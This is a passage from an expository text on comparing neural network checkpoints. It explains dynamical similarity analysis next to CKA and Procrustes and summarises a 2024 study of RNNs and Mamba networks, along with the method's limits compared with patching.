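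Congruity can't replace interventions because it depends on them to find the unimportant components. Its final comparison is also still geometric, so it can't distinguish the copying network from the swapping network on inputs whose two coordinates are equal. The variants could still provide a useful baseline for comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints are no further apart than one of them is from its own variants, which have different unimportant components, the distance between the checkpoints isn't evidence that the mechanism changed.

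### Comparing how states change over time

Some networks update a hidden state with the same weights at every time step. Two such networks can have matching states at each step but update them by different rules. Suppose one network stores a point on a circle by keeping it fixed, while the other moves the point a quarter-turn at each step. If both start from the same four evenly spaced points, a rotation aligns their states perfectly at any single time step. But the first network's update matrix is [1 0; 0 1] and the second's is [0 1; −1 0], and no rotation of the coordinates turns one into the other.

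Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares these rules. It takes a sequence of hidden states and combines each state with several earlier ones into a longer list. It then fits a matrix that predicts the next list from the current one. If T₁ and T₂ are the matrices for two networks, DSA looks for the rotation or reflection C that makes

‖T₁ − CT₂Cᵀ‖

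as small as possible. Procrustes aligns the states themselves, whereas this calculation aligns the rules that connect one state to the next.

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared DSA with CKA and Procrustes in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*. They first used simulated systems with added noise. DSA scores changed least as the noise decreased (0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA), but the researchers call this advantage very slight.

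They then trained recurrent networks to compare two signals, remember the answer during a delay, and choose the stronger or weaker signal. Earlier research had found that networks solve this task by combining the dynamics they learn for several simpler tasks that make it up. Networks pretrained on more of those simpler tasks should therefore be more similar to a network trained directly on the full task. Only DSA put the untrained, partly pretrained and fully pretrained networks in the expected order.

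Guilhot and colleagues also compared networks during six periods of training. Pairs whose dynamics differed more tended to differ more in accuracy, and again only DSA showed this pattern. But the relationship was weak (R² = 0.12), and the 3,456 comparisons reused the same networks at different times. Accuracy is also a crude stand-in for the computation, since networks with equal accuracy often had different dynamics.

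In a further analysis, networks that had practised every simpler task became more like the directly trained network as it learned the full task, while networks that had practised none became less like it. DSA didn't distinguish networks that had practised one simpler task from those that had practised two, so it captured broad differences in training better than gradual ones. The researchers don't know why DSA did better than CKA and Procrustes.

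The results for Mamba, a newer design that also updates a hidden state over time, show why similar dynamics may not mean the same computation. Under DSA, untrained Mamba networks were about as similar to networks trained on the full task as most of the pretrained ones were. Guilhot and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's hidden states may be rich enough for simple tasks even before training, so that training mainly changes the layers that read them, but they say this needs more testing. If it also holds within a single run, comparing an untrained checkpoint with a finished one could give nearly the same DSA score as comparing two finished checkpoints, even though the untrained one can't do the task.

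DSA can't replace patching, because it fits its rule only to states that the networks visited. A researcher can patch a single variable to put the network in a state it didn't visit, then run it forward. This tests how the state evolves and whether the output depends on that variable.
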